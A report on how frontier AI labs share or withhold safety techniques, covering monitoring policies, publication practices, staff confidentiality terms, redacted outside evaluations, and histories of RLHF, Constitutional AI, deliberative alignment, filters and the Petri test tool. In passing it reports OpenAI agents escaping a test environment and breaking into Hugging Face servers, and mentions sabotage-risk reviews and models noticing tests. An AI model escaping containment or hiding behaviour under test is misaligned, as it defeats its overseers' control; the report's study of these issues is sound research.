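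Eligible customers may use Fable without data storage until the new system is ready, which on Bedrock means through 31 December 2026. Real-time classifiers still check their requests, but attacks that unfold over days or weeks are harder to find during this period. Anthropic said in June that stored data allowed it to study jailbreaks and reduce the danger from them. It may permanently lose some of this ability, because if warnings go only to customers, its researchers will see fewer real attacks unless customers choose to report them.

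OpenAI worked on the same problem. In August it was testing Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse across related requests while keeping zero data retention (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). OpenAI would receive only a narrow safety signal. The Stack called OpenAI's policy similar to the one Anthropic announced about two weeks later. Anthropic is unlikely to have consulted 100 customers and copied a rival's design in that time, so the two labs probably faced the same demands, in some cases from the same customers.

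### What a cloud provider learns from several labs

Hosting a model on a partner's cloud extends its safeguards to customers much more reliably than it spreads the techniques behind them. A bank that uses Fable through any of the three clouds gets Anthropic's classifiers, but under the providers' published rules, neither the bank nor the provider has a right to learn how Anthropic built them. Anthropic runs the detection even when the monitoring data is stored in the customer's own account.

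AWS's new role in human review is a partial exception. Its reviewers have to recognise misuse of Fable, so Anthropic probably had to explain what it was worried about, or at least approve the criteria. AWS could use some of that know-how to protect other labs' models.

The best evidence that a cloud provider carries a practice from one lab to another comes from Google. Google Cloud does not log prompts by default for most models from other developers. For the most capable ones, it has stricter rules: it stores all requests and answers for 30 days and runs automated searches for misuse. In August 2026, Google Cloud listed only Claude models under these rules. By November, the list also included four families of OpenAI models, which Google Cloud had begun offering in October. Google had also introduced 30-day logging for a version of its own Gemini 4 Argon that has looser limits on cybersecurity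 work, though that policy exempts customers with negotiated contracts from human review.

Google may have learned from monitoring Claude that its strongest models needed similar treatment, or OpenAI might equally have asked for these terms itself. Either way, Google applied to one lab's models a procedure for storing and checking data that it already ran for another's, and no classifier design passed between the labs.

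Amazon's rules for the two labs still differ. It stores all Fable traffic, but stores requests to OpenAI's proprietary models only if a classifier flags them. This suggests that Amazon adapts its monitoring to each lab's requirements instead of applying what it learns from one lab to the other.

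## What firms withhold, and the confidentiality terms behind it

Customers of a cloud platform get the protection of a lab's safeguards without learning how the lab built them. If a rival lab learns how, it is usually from a published paper. Papers are easy to count, but research that stays inside a company leaves few public traces, so most of the evidence about it comes from current and former employees.

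### What a count of papers can measure

In 2024 Delaney and colleagues counted the papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published between January 2022 and July 2024. They searched the companies' websites and a large online archive of research papers, and included a paper if one of the companies had posted it or employed its first author. They found 80 papers and put each in the category that fitted best.

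| Research area | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback, including RLHF | 31 |
| Interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness to attacks and unusual inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Safety by design, such as formal proofs about behaviour | 2 |
| Unlearning, or removing dangerous abilities | 2 |
| Model organisms, or small demonstrations of deception and similar faults | 1 |
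| Interactions between several AI systems | 0 |
| Control of models that may not share their developer's aims | 0 |

An earlier version of the study left out some relevant papers because of faulty code. Delaney and colleagues corrected the error in September 2024, so anyone quoting the study should check which version the figures come from.

The 31 papers on human feedback are evidence against the view that labs hide whatever is commercially valuable. But the count doesn't show how much similar work the labs left unpublished.

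The number of papers a lab publishes does not show how much it withholds. Suppose one lab finishes 40 safety projects and publishes 30, while another finishes 12 and publishes them all. The first lab has two and a half times as many papers, but only it has withheld any work. A count of zero papers on controlling untrusted models could mean that the labs did no such work or that they did not publish it. A paper also counts the same whether or not it leaves out details a rival would need, and whether it appears at once or a year late. To measure withholding, a researcher would need a list of finished projects and a record of what the lab decided about each.

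Delaney and colleagues tried to work around this problem by asking which research the companies had reason to do, published or not. They left out the values of staff and leaders because it was unclear how those would affect the choice of research. They expected the companies to remain weakly motivated to work in three areas with few or no papers: model organisms, interactions between AI systems, and safety by design.

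This helps a funder who wants to know which research areas companies will neglect. It is less helpful on secrecy, because a method's commercial usefulness gives a lab a reason both to do the research and to keep the results from competitors. The gap between work done and work published could therefore be widest in the areas with the most papers.

### Accounts from inside the labs

The term "safety hoarding" comes from a 2025 online essay, *On closed-door AI safety research*, whose author searched for frontier labs' publication policies and questioned current and former employees. The author is confident that the labs keep some safety research internal but much less confident about why, and suggests that innocent reasons, such as lack of time, probably explain most of the unpublished work.

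In a July 2025 account of working at OpenAI, Calvin French-Owen wrote that many people there worked on safety, mainly on practical risks such as hate speech, self-harm and help with biological weapons, but added, "Most of the work which is done isn't published". According to Willison (2025), in *Reflections on OpenAI*, French-Owen spent just over a year at the company, during which it grew from 1,000 to 3,000 people. French-Owen had time to form an impression, but could not have followed every safety project in a company growing that fast.

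Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, wrote in an online discussion of French-Owen's account that OpenAI publishes most of its research on existential risk, meaning the danger that AI could destroy humanity or permanently disempower it. Gao said the work it keeps private is usually about practical risks. Both accounts can be true if practical risks make up a large enough share of OpenAI's safety work. Most of the total could then stay private even if the company publishes nearly everything on existential risk.

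Gao had never met resistance to publishing, but warned that this experience might be unusual. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, replied that he had met resistance on several projects that drew attention to existential risk. An unnamed former policy researcher at OpenAI said that approval had become harder to get over the years, especially for papers that described a problem without offering a solution. Another former employee said that OpenAI's now-disbanded Superalignment team had mostly been free to publish. This person also said that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally", which would help labs whose researchers live in the same city more than labs abroad.

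Google DeepMind has the strictest publicly known rules of the three. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, reported that the lab had tightened its vetting of papers, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Papers on generative AI that the lab considers "strategic" have to wait six months, and researchers often have to persuade several colleagues that a paper should be published. One current researcher, quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), could not imagine the company now releasing its papers on the transformer, the design behind modern language models.

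The embargo applies to strategic papers in general, not safety papers specifically, but the report also described decisions closer to safety. According to Sherwood News' summary, *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, former researchers said DeepMind had held back work that showed Google's models performing worse than others and work that revealed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. OpenAI could have used the work on its weaknesses to make its models safer. Withholding that work was not necessarily a bad decision, because DeepMind might still have told OpenAI privately, and publishing unfixed weaknesses could have helped attackers.

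The essay's account of Anthropic is the most favourable, but it relies on statements from only two employees. In late 2023 a prominent member of the technical staff said the company's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, though it did not publish everything. More recently a senior researcher said staff were "generally very free to publish things", and that teams weighed a paper's usefulness against the work of writing it.

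The essay's list of motives for withholding safety research doesn't include a licence or a cloud partner, and nobody quoted in the essay mentions one, though many researchers never see a partnership contract. DeepMind belongs to Google and needs no outside cloud partner, yet it has the strictest reported rules. Anthropic sells through three clouds, and the testimony about it is the most favourable. OpenAI, whose licence to Microsoft was still exclusive in 2025, falls between them. Three labs are far too few to separate the effect of contracts from that of management or culture, but DeepMind's case shows that a lab can restrict publication heavily without an exclusive licence.

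All of this testimony has weaknesses. Readers cannot ask an anonymous employee for details, or tell whether two anonymous accounts come from the same person. Current staff have reason to speak well of their employer, and former staff may have left because they were unhappy. Most researchers know only what happened to their own team's papers. Confidentiality agreements also prevent the best-informed people from giving examples, which may be why none of those quoted in the essay names a technique that a rival needed and did not get. The accounts are good evidence that labs withhold safety research, but not of how much difference it makes.

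### Telling hoarding from innocent reasons

A lab may withhold safety research because others could misuse it, as with details of a successful attack on a released model. Research on how AI systems misbehave might also end up in the training data of later models and teach them to misbehave, a worry the essay credits to the researcher Alex Turner.

Labs may also withhold a safety method because it would make rivals' models more capable. For example, a method that stops a model from cheating on its programming tests makes the model both safer and a better programmer. A lab might keep such a method private for a commercial reason, to keep the improvement for itself, or because it does not want to speed up AI development everywhere.

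The *effort of publication* is easy to underestimate. A safety team that has just fixed a problem in a product may have no time to write a paper, particularly if the company rewards product improvements but not publications. Much of the work is also engineering that builds on published methods, and the team may not think it novel enough for a paper, even though a rival could learn a good deal from many such small improvements.

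A lab may withhold a paper to avoid embarrassment, whether the paper describes an unsolved problem or a solution. If the lab discovers an effective technique but finds it too expensive to use, publishing it would invite people to ask why the lab's own models lack it.

*Safety hoarding*, the last reason, has several possible motives. A lab may want business customers to see it as the only safe supplier. It may expect stricter laws and want to be the first to comply, or it may wait until the public cares more about safety and will give it more credit. The essay also explains why waiting might not help, since reputations take years to build and a rival might discover the same technique in the meantime.

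These reasons lead to different behaviour, so an observer with enough access could tell some of them apart.

| Reason for withholding | What a lab with this reason would tend to do |
|---|---|
| Danger of misuse | Tell affected rivals and governments privately, and publish after a fix |
| Benefit to rivals' capabilities | Publish whatever improves safety alone, and keep back the rest |
| Effort of publication | Answer questions, give talks and let outsiders write up the work |
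| Embarrassment | Publish flattering results and hold back unflattering ones, whatever their value to rivals |
| Safety hoarding | Refuse rivals even in private, and publish once they have caught up |

Hoarding would be clearest if a lab had finished a paper on a technique that is safe to reveal and does little to improve capabilities, but refused to show it to a rival even under a confidentiality agreement. When the research does improve capabilities, a lab that uses the method to strengthen its own products is unlikely to be withholding it only to slow down AI development.

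By this standard, DeepMind's embargo looks more commercial than protective. Fortune (2026) described its purpose as keeping competitors from benefiting. A six-month wait might give a company time to fix a jailbreak, but most dangerous knowledge is still dangerous after that. The wait also doesn't reduce the time needed to write a paper, though it does preserve a lead over competitors. It is unclear from the published accounts whether DeepMind applies the embargo to safety techniques with little commercial value.

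The reasons reviewers give for rejecting papers would be the most direct evidence. But reviewers might cite danger because it sounds better than competition, much as carmakers may have used privacy as an excuse for not sharing crash data. An auditor would need to compare the stated reasons with what the lab did. The essay similarly proposes that outside auditors see a lab's safety research under a confidentiality agreement and certify that the lab has met a minimum standard of openness.

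Withholding safety techniques might have one benefit. If labs could not copy each other, each would need its own safety team, and a team that developed a technique itself would probably understand it better and apply it more skilfully. The money spent on that team would also not go to making models more powerful. But several teams then solve the same problem while other problems go unsolved, and outside researchers have to guess what the labs already know. A lab with a weak safety team may also release a model that a competitor's technique would have made safer. The benefit depends on labs hiring the extra researchers, and a lab in a hurry may do without the technique instead.

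### Terms that bind staff

When a lab does not publish a technique, its employees are the most likely people to take it elsewhere. Their confidentiality agreements usually still apply after they leave. A researcher who joins a rival may use general skills but not specific secrets, and with something like a training recipe it is hard to tell the two apart. A cautious researcher may therefore avoid a method altogether, even where using some of it would be legal.

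Non-disparagement agreements forbid people to criticise a company. They do little to stop know-how from spreading, but they make it harder for outsiders to learn what the company withholds. OpenAI used to ask departing staff to sign one, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. After press reports about this in May 2024, the company said it would not enforce the agreements and removed them from its standard exit documents. If someone who left before then has not criticised the company, that is weak evidence that they had no complaints.

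California's ban on non-competes gives researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic unusual freedom to change jobs. The state also refuses to enforce non-competes signed elsewhere. A researcher in San Francisco can normally resign and start work at a rival within days, but is still bound by the old confidentiality agreement.

An employer elsewhere may be able to delay the move. British companies often put people who have resigned on garden leave, which means they stay on the payroll through their notice period but do no work and may not start another job. English courts also enforce non-competes that they consider reasonable. Both options are open to DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. As with the embargo on papers, rivals would still get the know-how after six months of leave, but some of it would be out of date by then.

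Anthropic employees lose a class of voting stock if they join a competitor, Rijo reported. This rule discourages such moves without forbidding them, and its strength depends on what the stock is worth to the employee. If an employee loses only votes, the rule mainly keeps people who work for competitors from influencing Anthropic. If the employee loses a valuable shareholding, the rule could work like a non-compete, and California's ban on non-competes might then apply. In either case, the rule doesn't restrict what employees tell colleagues at other labs while they still work at Anthropic.

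Many people still move between competing firms. Fortune reported figures from Zeki, a research firm, showing that of the researchers and advanced engineers who had left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, a quarter went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. The figures do not separate safety researchers from the rest.

Zeki also found that DeepMind's balance of arrivals and departures worsened at about the time it tightened its publication rules. Zeki's researchers suggested that the rules may have made the lab less attractive to people who want to publish. The timing could be a coincidence, since competitors were also recruiting hard. But if the suggestion is right, the embargo is partly self-defeating, because departing researchers take with them some of the knowledge it keeps out of papers.

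### What an outside evaluator may publish

Labs increasingly let independent organisations examine their unpublished work. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training and computing power, was commercially sensitive. It would instead give evaluators deep access and have them publish evidence and conclusions. A team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, was the first to get what Anthropic called "employee-like access".

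METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its team worked at the company between 12 August and 29 October 2026, putting in the hours of roughly two and a half full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. METR was not paid, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR did not request or receive access to try the unreleased models itself.

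METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with its terms of publication. Anthropic could remove any information that was not already public. METR could reveal whether Anthropic had done so and whether a finding depended heavily on the removed information. METR could also share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. A table in the assessment lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, though some items were hard to describe without revealing them.

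Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details had commercial value and might help competitors speed up their research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it. METR also wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the assessment at all, and suggested that Congress subpoena the full version.

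The redactions show how a lab can let an outsider study its secrets without making them public. Publication would end trade secret protection, so a lab that shows a method to an evaluator needs both a promise of confidentiality and the power to stop the evaluator from publishing it. The redacted evidence concerned the pace of AI research, so the redactions do not show that Anthropic hid a safety technique.

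Anthropic has sometimes redacted less. METR (2025) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk that the company's models might sabotage its work, and found the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

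The subject matter probably explains much of the difference. Evidence about how to do research faster is extremely useful to a competitor, while evidence about whether a company's agents might escape its control has limited commercial use. If labs treat techniques the same way, they will let evaluators describe a filter for dangerous requests more freely than a training method that also improves performance. But METR also had deeper access in autumn 2026 than in its earlier work, so Anthropic had more to remove.

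An evaluator that works inside several labs could notice that one lacks a safety technique that another has. Under terms like Anthropic's, it presumably could not describe the technique to the lab that lacked it. But it might be able to reveal that an important technique existed and that its owner would not share it, just as METR revealed that important evidence was missing. Even that could give the lab a useful hint. The evaluator could also apply the tests for hoarding, because it could see which finished projects a lab had decided not to publish and why.

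### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

For this to work, employees have to feel safe talking to evaluators, which became doubtful at OpenAI in October 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that the company had fired three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. A week later the three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, denied in an open letter that they had mishandled sensitive information, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026).

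OpenAI replied on 9 October that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, notes that the company was no more specific.

OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate an incident, disclosed in July, in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak said that OpenAI attributed his dismissal to the way he had communicated with METR and gave no further details. He also said that talking to METR was his job.

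Balesni's case relates more directly to the spread of safety techniques between firms, because he was working with other companies on OpenAI's commitments to preserve the ability to monitor AI systems. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

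An outsider cannot settle this dispute. OpenAI has not published the results of its investigation and has legal and commercial reasons to say little. The researchers know what they shared, but they have an interest in defending their conduct. Both sides could be partly right. Someone can share information for the sake of safety and still break a clear rule, and a company can enforce a rule more strictly against people whose work has become inconvenient.

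The dismissals could discourage sharing whichever side is right. The three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the case had made colleagues afraid to speak freely. They were describing a concern rather than a measured effect, but the effect is plausible. An employee who shares a useful detail with an evaluator or another lab gets little personal benefit and now has reason to think that a misjudgement could get them fired, so the safest response is to share less than the rules allow.

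OpenAI could limit this effect without revealing anything about the three. It could publish rules on what staff may tell evaluators and other labs, name someone who can approve doubtful cases quickly, and promise not to punish anyone who follows that person's advice. If staff then still shared less with METR or worked less with other labs, unclear rules would no longer be a good explanation.

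## Histories of particular techniques

Once a lab has published a method, its employees can discuss it freely. AI firms often cite the papers behind their own methods, so readers can trace some techniques from the lab that disclosed them to the rivals that used them. A citation gives only the latest date by which a firm adopted a method, because the firm may have used it for months before writing about it. Firms may also use methods they never write about.

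### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

DeepMind and OpenAI, two competing labs, introduced the modern form of RLHF together. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes using it to train software to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Three of the six authors worked at DeepMind and at least two at OpenAI. OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft began two years later.

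In these experiments, people watched pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds and chose the better one. The researchers trained a reward model, a network that predicts such choices by giving each clip a score. If the first clip's score is higher by *d*, the predicted probability that a person prefers it is 1/(1 + *e*^(−*d*)). This probability is 50 per cent when the scores are equal, 73 per cent when the first clip leads by 1, and 88 per cent when it leads by 2. The researchers then trained the software to get high scores from the reward model, which could rate far more attempts than a person could watch. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of human feedback.

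Christiano and colleagues followed the same basic approach as academic studies from 2012 and 2014, but made it work on much harder tasks. They also published practical details that other researchers would have had to find by trial and error. For example, they got better results by assuming that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time.

After 2017 the method spread through researchers changing jobs as well as through papers. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic in 2021. Both worked on Anthropic's paper on RLHF for language models, published in April 2022. OpenAI's detailed paper had come out only a month earlier, so Anthropic can hardly have learned the method from it. Jan Leike moved from DeepMind to OpenAI, and later to Anthropic.

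Google's report on its first Gemini models, *Gemini* (2023), also describes using RLHF for safety training. It cites Anthropic's April 2022 paper on balancing helpfulness against harm, although Google's own lab had helped develop RLHF.

### Anthropic's constitutional training

In December 2022 Anthropic published *Constitutional AI*, which describes a way to train a model using a short list of written principles, called a constitution, instead of human judgements about harm. The model answers a request, criticises its answer against one principle and rewrites it. Anthropic fine-tunes the model on the rewritten answers. A model then compares pairs of answers under a randomly chosen principle, and these comparisons train a reward model, much as human choices do in RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, calls Constitutional AI the earliest documented large-scale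 use of model-generated data in RLHF.

The method also had commercial appeal. A developer that changes its mind about what a model should refuse can edit the principles instead of paying people to rank thousands of new answers. Anthropic also wanted its model to explain its objections to harmful requests rather than evade them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a work of legal scholarship, cites results in which training on AI feedback improved some kinds of reasoning and reduced hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact.

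OpenAI was the first rival to express interest in Anthropic's Constitutional AI. In August 2023, *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* contrasted OpenAI's approach with Anthropic's, but described some planned work as "inspired by Constitutional AI". OpenAI planned to discover new risks by having models find harmful content from a general description of what counts as harmful. It did not say that it had trained a model with Anthropic's method.

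Google experimented with the idea before using it in a product. In October 2023, *ConstitutionMaker* (Petridis, Donsbach and colleagues, 2023) presented a Google Research tool that turns a user's complaints about a chatbot into principles. The tool adds these principles to the chatbot's instructions rather than training the chatbot on them.

Two months later, the Gemini report described a training recipe "loosely inspired from Constitutional AI". Google used variants of its own content policies as constitutions. A language model revised answers to harmful requests and chose among several candidate answers, and Google trained Gemini on the results. Google reported that in Gemini Pro the recipe fixed most of the harmful text responses the company had identified, with no noticeable loss of helpfulness.

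Chinese firms followed. Alibaba's *Qwen2 Technical Report* (July 2024) has a section on generating training data automatically, and an online summary of the report lists "constitutional signals" among the methods. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (December 2024) is more explicit, stating that "we employ the constitutional AI approach". DeepSeek had its model vote on the quality of its own answers, and used the votes as a reward where no program could check the answer.

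DeepSeek reported that a method Anthropic had developed to make models less harmful gave much better results on subjective evaluations. It presented the method more as a way for language models to improve themselves than as protection against misuse. The method had spread to DeepSeek largely because it also made models better.

### OpenAI's deliberative alignment

Deliberative alignment teaches a model the text of its safety rules and trains it to reason about them before answering. The name appears in the o1 system card, a document on the model's risks and tests that OpenAI (2024) updated on 5 December 2024. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) explained the method two weeks later.

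OpenAI starts with a reasoning model that has had no safety training. It gives the model a request along with the relevant rules, and the model writes out its reasoning and an answer. OpenAI then fine-tunes the model on these examples with the rules removed, so the model learns to recall the rules without seeing them. A reward model that is given the rules then scores further answers, and OpenAI uses the scores to improve the model's reasoning. OpenAI pointed out that in Constitutional AI, the principles help to produce the training data but the model does not learn their text.

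In OpenAI's example, a user hides a request for untraceable payments in a simple code and tells the model not to reveal the decoded message. The model decodes the request, works out that the user is trying to evade the police, and refuses. OpenAI also reported that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and refused fewer harmless requests.

OpenAI did not offer code, training data or weights in its announcement. Outside researchers soon built their own versions, and *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) lists several that used DeepSeek's distilled models. These projects are not evidence that DeepSeek adopted the method, because anyone could download those models and train them further.

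No rival firm is known to have used deliberative alignment. Google may already have been working on something similar. An expanded version of the Gemini report from 2024 mentions "more advanced chain-of-thought recipes based on our safety policies", which were meant to teach Gemini general concepts instead of individual examples of harm. The passage is too short to show whether Gemini reasoned about the policies while answering users. Even so, if Google later announced a method like OpenAI's, the resemblance would not prove that Google had copied it.

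Microsoft's licence probably entitled it to deliberative alignment before OpenAI published the method. However, OpenAI used the method to train o1, and it reportedly failed to document o1's reasoning for Microsoft. Microsoft may therefore have learned much of the method from the public paper.

### Filters for dangerous requests

Several firms developed filters at about the same time, which makes their history harder to trace. In 2022 OpenAI offered customers a free service that flagged harmful text. It also released an evaluation dataset and a paper on how it had trained the filter. Customers could use the service only on content from OpenAI's own models, so a rival could study the method but not use the service to protect its own products. The current version is also free and checks images as well as text.

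In December 2023 Meta released the weights of Llama Guard, a small language model that reads a conversation along with a list of forbidden categories and labels it safe or unsafe. A developer can change the list without retraining the model. In April 2024 Nvidia, which also develops language models, introduced filters made by training Llama Guard further on Nvidia's own data. Nvidia sells chips to Meta, but it did not need that relationship to get Llama Guard, because anyone could download the weights.

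Meta's licence let most firms use and adapt Llama Guard for free, but any company with more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released Llama 2, which would have included Google, had to ask for permission. The licence also prohibited firms from using Llama or its outputs to improve other language models, so a rival could run Llama Guard alongside its own model but could not train that model on Llama Guard's classifications.

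Anthropic uses a constitution differently in its classifiers than in its model training. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the constitution defines harmful and acceptable content, and Anthropic uses it to generate examples for training two filters. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it. Together they are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on many dangerous requests. If a new threat appears, Anthropic can amend the constitution and generate more examples. It published the method but did not release the classifiers.

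A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reduced the compute the system needs by using a more compute-intensive classifier only when a simpler check flags something. The new system also evaluates each answer in the context of the conversation, because attackers can make a dangerous answer look harmless by itself.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* cites a tiered filter that OpenAI described in 2025, which starts with a quick check for whether the content is about biology. Anthropic may have borrowed the idea of tiers from OpenAI, although running the cheap check first is an obvious way to save money. It is not established whether OpenAI took anything from Anthropic's first classifier paper, and OpenAI had already been training filters for years.

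### Petri and other open tests

Petri automates tests for behaviour such as deception. Anthropic says that one AI model acts as an auditor and puts the model being tested into simulated situations, while another acts as a judge and scores the transcripts. Anthropic released the code in October 2025, and The Decoder reported that it was based on Inspect, a testing framework that the UK's AI Security Institute had already shared.

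The institute had already used an early version of Petri to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. It later made the tool a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. In January, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and made it harder for models to notice that they were being tested.

Anthropic's announcements do not name a rival lab among Petri's users. Anthropic had used its auditing tools on OpenAI's models when the two labs tested each other's models, but this does not mean that OpenAI adopted the tools. However, a rival could download Petri and use it without leaving a public record.

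A lab may be reluctant to publish its scores on a test that a competitor controls. Anthropic seems to have anticipated this. In May, it transferred development of its AI test tool Petri to Meridian Labs, an independent non-profit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*), because it wanted the whole industry to regard the results as neutral. If Anthropic's ownership was what discouraged rivals from reporting Petri results, more of them should start to do so now.

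### Did partners get the techniques sooner?

In the table, "not established" means the published evidence does not settle the point. Each delay is the time from the first disclosure to the date of the document that reports the use.

| Technique and first disclosure | What was released | Documented use by another firm | Delay | Licence or cloud partnership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF: OpenAI and DeepMind, June 2017 | Idea | DeepMind, as co-developer | None | None |
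| Constitutional AI: Anthropic, December 2022 | Idea | OpenAI, August 2023 (plan only) | 8 months | None known |
| | | Google, December 2023 | 12 months | Google was a cloud partner and investor |
| | | Alibaba, July 2024 | 19 months | None known |
| | | DeepSeek, December 2024 | 24 months | None known |
| Deliberative alignment: OpenAI, December 2024 | Idea | Not established | Not established | Not established |
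| Llama Guard: Meta, December 2023 | Idea and weights | Nvidia, April 2024 | 4 months | Meta's public licence |
| Constitutional classifiers: Anthropic, January 2025 | Idea | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Petri: Anthropic, October 2025 | Idea and code | Not established | Not established | Open-source licence |

Constitutional AI is the only technique with dated reports from both a partner and unconnected firms. Google, Anthropic's partner, was the first of three firms to report using it in training, in the Gemini report. Google would come first one time in three even if the order were random. OpenAI, which had no partnership with Anthropic, had announced its interest in the technique four months earlier.

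The 24-month delay for DeepSeek is also misleading, because the company did not exist until mid-2023, whereas Google already had a large AI lab when Anthropic's paper came out. DeepSeek's delay was about 17 months from its founding. Google's report cites the public paper and describes a recipe based on Google's own policies, so it contains no evidence that the partnership gave Google a head start.

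The evidence is even weaker for exclusive licences. The relevant one is Microsoft's licence from OpenAI, but there is no dated public account of Microsoft training its own model with deliberative alignment. RLHF, at least, spread despite an exclusive licence, because people who already knew the method were free to leave OpenAI. Anthropic published its version while Microsoft's GPT-3 licence was in force.

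The table also leaves out unpublished techniques, for which partnerships may matter most, such as a training recipe that a lab explained only to its cloud partner. Unconnected rivals had an unusually good chance of catching up on the techniques in the table because all of them were public. The table could therefore show no advantage for partners even if they regularly received better unpublished methods.

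RLHF and Constitutional AI spread partly because they made models more useful, which filters for dangerous requests mostly don't do. The lack of documented adoption of the classifiers and Petri is consistent with that explanation, but they are also newer. Firms may not have reported using them yet, especially if they now reveal less about their training than they did in 2023.

### From an idea to a working technique

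The delays measure how long an idea took to appear in another firm's work, which may be much shorter than the time needed to apply it well. Deliberative alignment is the clearest example. OpenAI explained each step in December 2024, but *STAR-1* (2025) said the following April that earlier work had not supplied concrete policies or datasets, leaving the method's "practical implementation unresolved".

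OpenAI kept its rules and data private, so STAR-1 had to create its own. It defined eight categories of harm and wrote rules for each, drawing on the usage policies of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. It then used DeepSeek's R1 model to generate reasoning based on these rules, and reduced the results to about 1,000 training examples. Outsiders thus had a usable version of the technique within four months, but it relied on different rules and data from OpenAI's. Anyone comparing the two versions would need to know how much of o1's safety came from the published steps and how much from OpenAI's private rules and data.

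Copying the steps may also leave problems unsolved. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes some unsafe behaviour after this kind of training to the base model. A rival with a different base model might therefore get different results from the same training method.

Google's account of Gemini leaves similar gaps. It says that the quality of training data matters more than the quantity and that a reward model needs examples in which refusing is the better answer, and it mentions about 20 types of harm. But a rival would still have to find the right examples and the right balance between helpfulness and safety.

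Writing a good constitution is also difficult, so a firm that knows only that constitutions work still has much to learn. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) compared 339 ways of guiding Gemini 1.5 Pro's judgements about what robots should do, nearly all of them constitutions. The best constitution matched human judgements 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. Longer constitutions tended to do better, as did those that a model had revised automatically. However, the best one was about 300,000 characters long, which may be too long for a robot to use in practice.

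### Copying the behaviour documents

OpenAI and Anthropic have given away the text of the documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI released a new version of its Model Spec in February 2025 under CC0, a legal tool for giving up copyright as far as the law allows. Anthropic released its new constitution under CC0 in January 2026. A rival may copy, change or sell either document without permission or credit.

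It is not clear whether any rival lab has done so. Because CC0 does not require credit, a lab could borrow a passage without anyone noticing. Researchers have been more open about borrowing. *C3AI* (2025) collected 495 possible principles from five sources, including an earlier Anthropic constitution, and rewrote some of them as instructions for AI models.

Commercial labs have reasons to write their own behaviour documents, which reflect a company's products, its legal risks and its view of what users should be able to do. Google, for instance, used Anthropic's idea of training with a constitution but supplied its own content policies. It did not need a copyright licence because copyright protects wording, not methods.

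CC0 also expressly excludes patent rights from its waiver, so a lab could release its constitution under CC0 and still hold a patent on a way of training models with it.

### Patents on safety techniques

Frontier labs have applied for few patents. Axios' *Patents for AI agents accelerate* (2026) reported that OpenAI filed 27 US applications in 2025 and Anthropic seven. DeepSeek and xAI filed none for AI. Google, by contrast, filed 671 and Microsoft 585. These figures do not separate safety techniques from other AI inventions.

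PatentVest's *What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?* (2026) examined OpenAI's 69 patent families, which are groups of filings on the same invention. OpenAI had filed 49 of them itself and got the rest by acquiring two start-ups. PatentVest found no patent on a method for training a model to behave well. It also reported that Anthropic had filed only one of its roughly 17 families itself, which covered a model that operates a computer.

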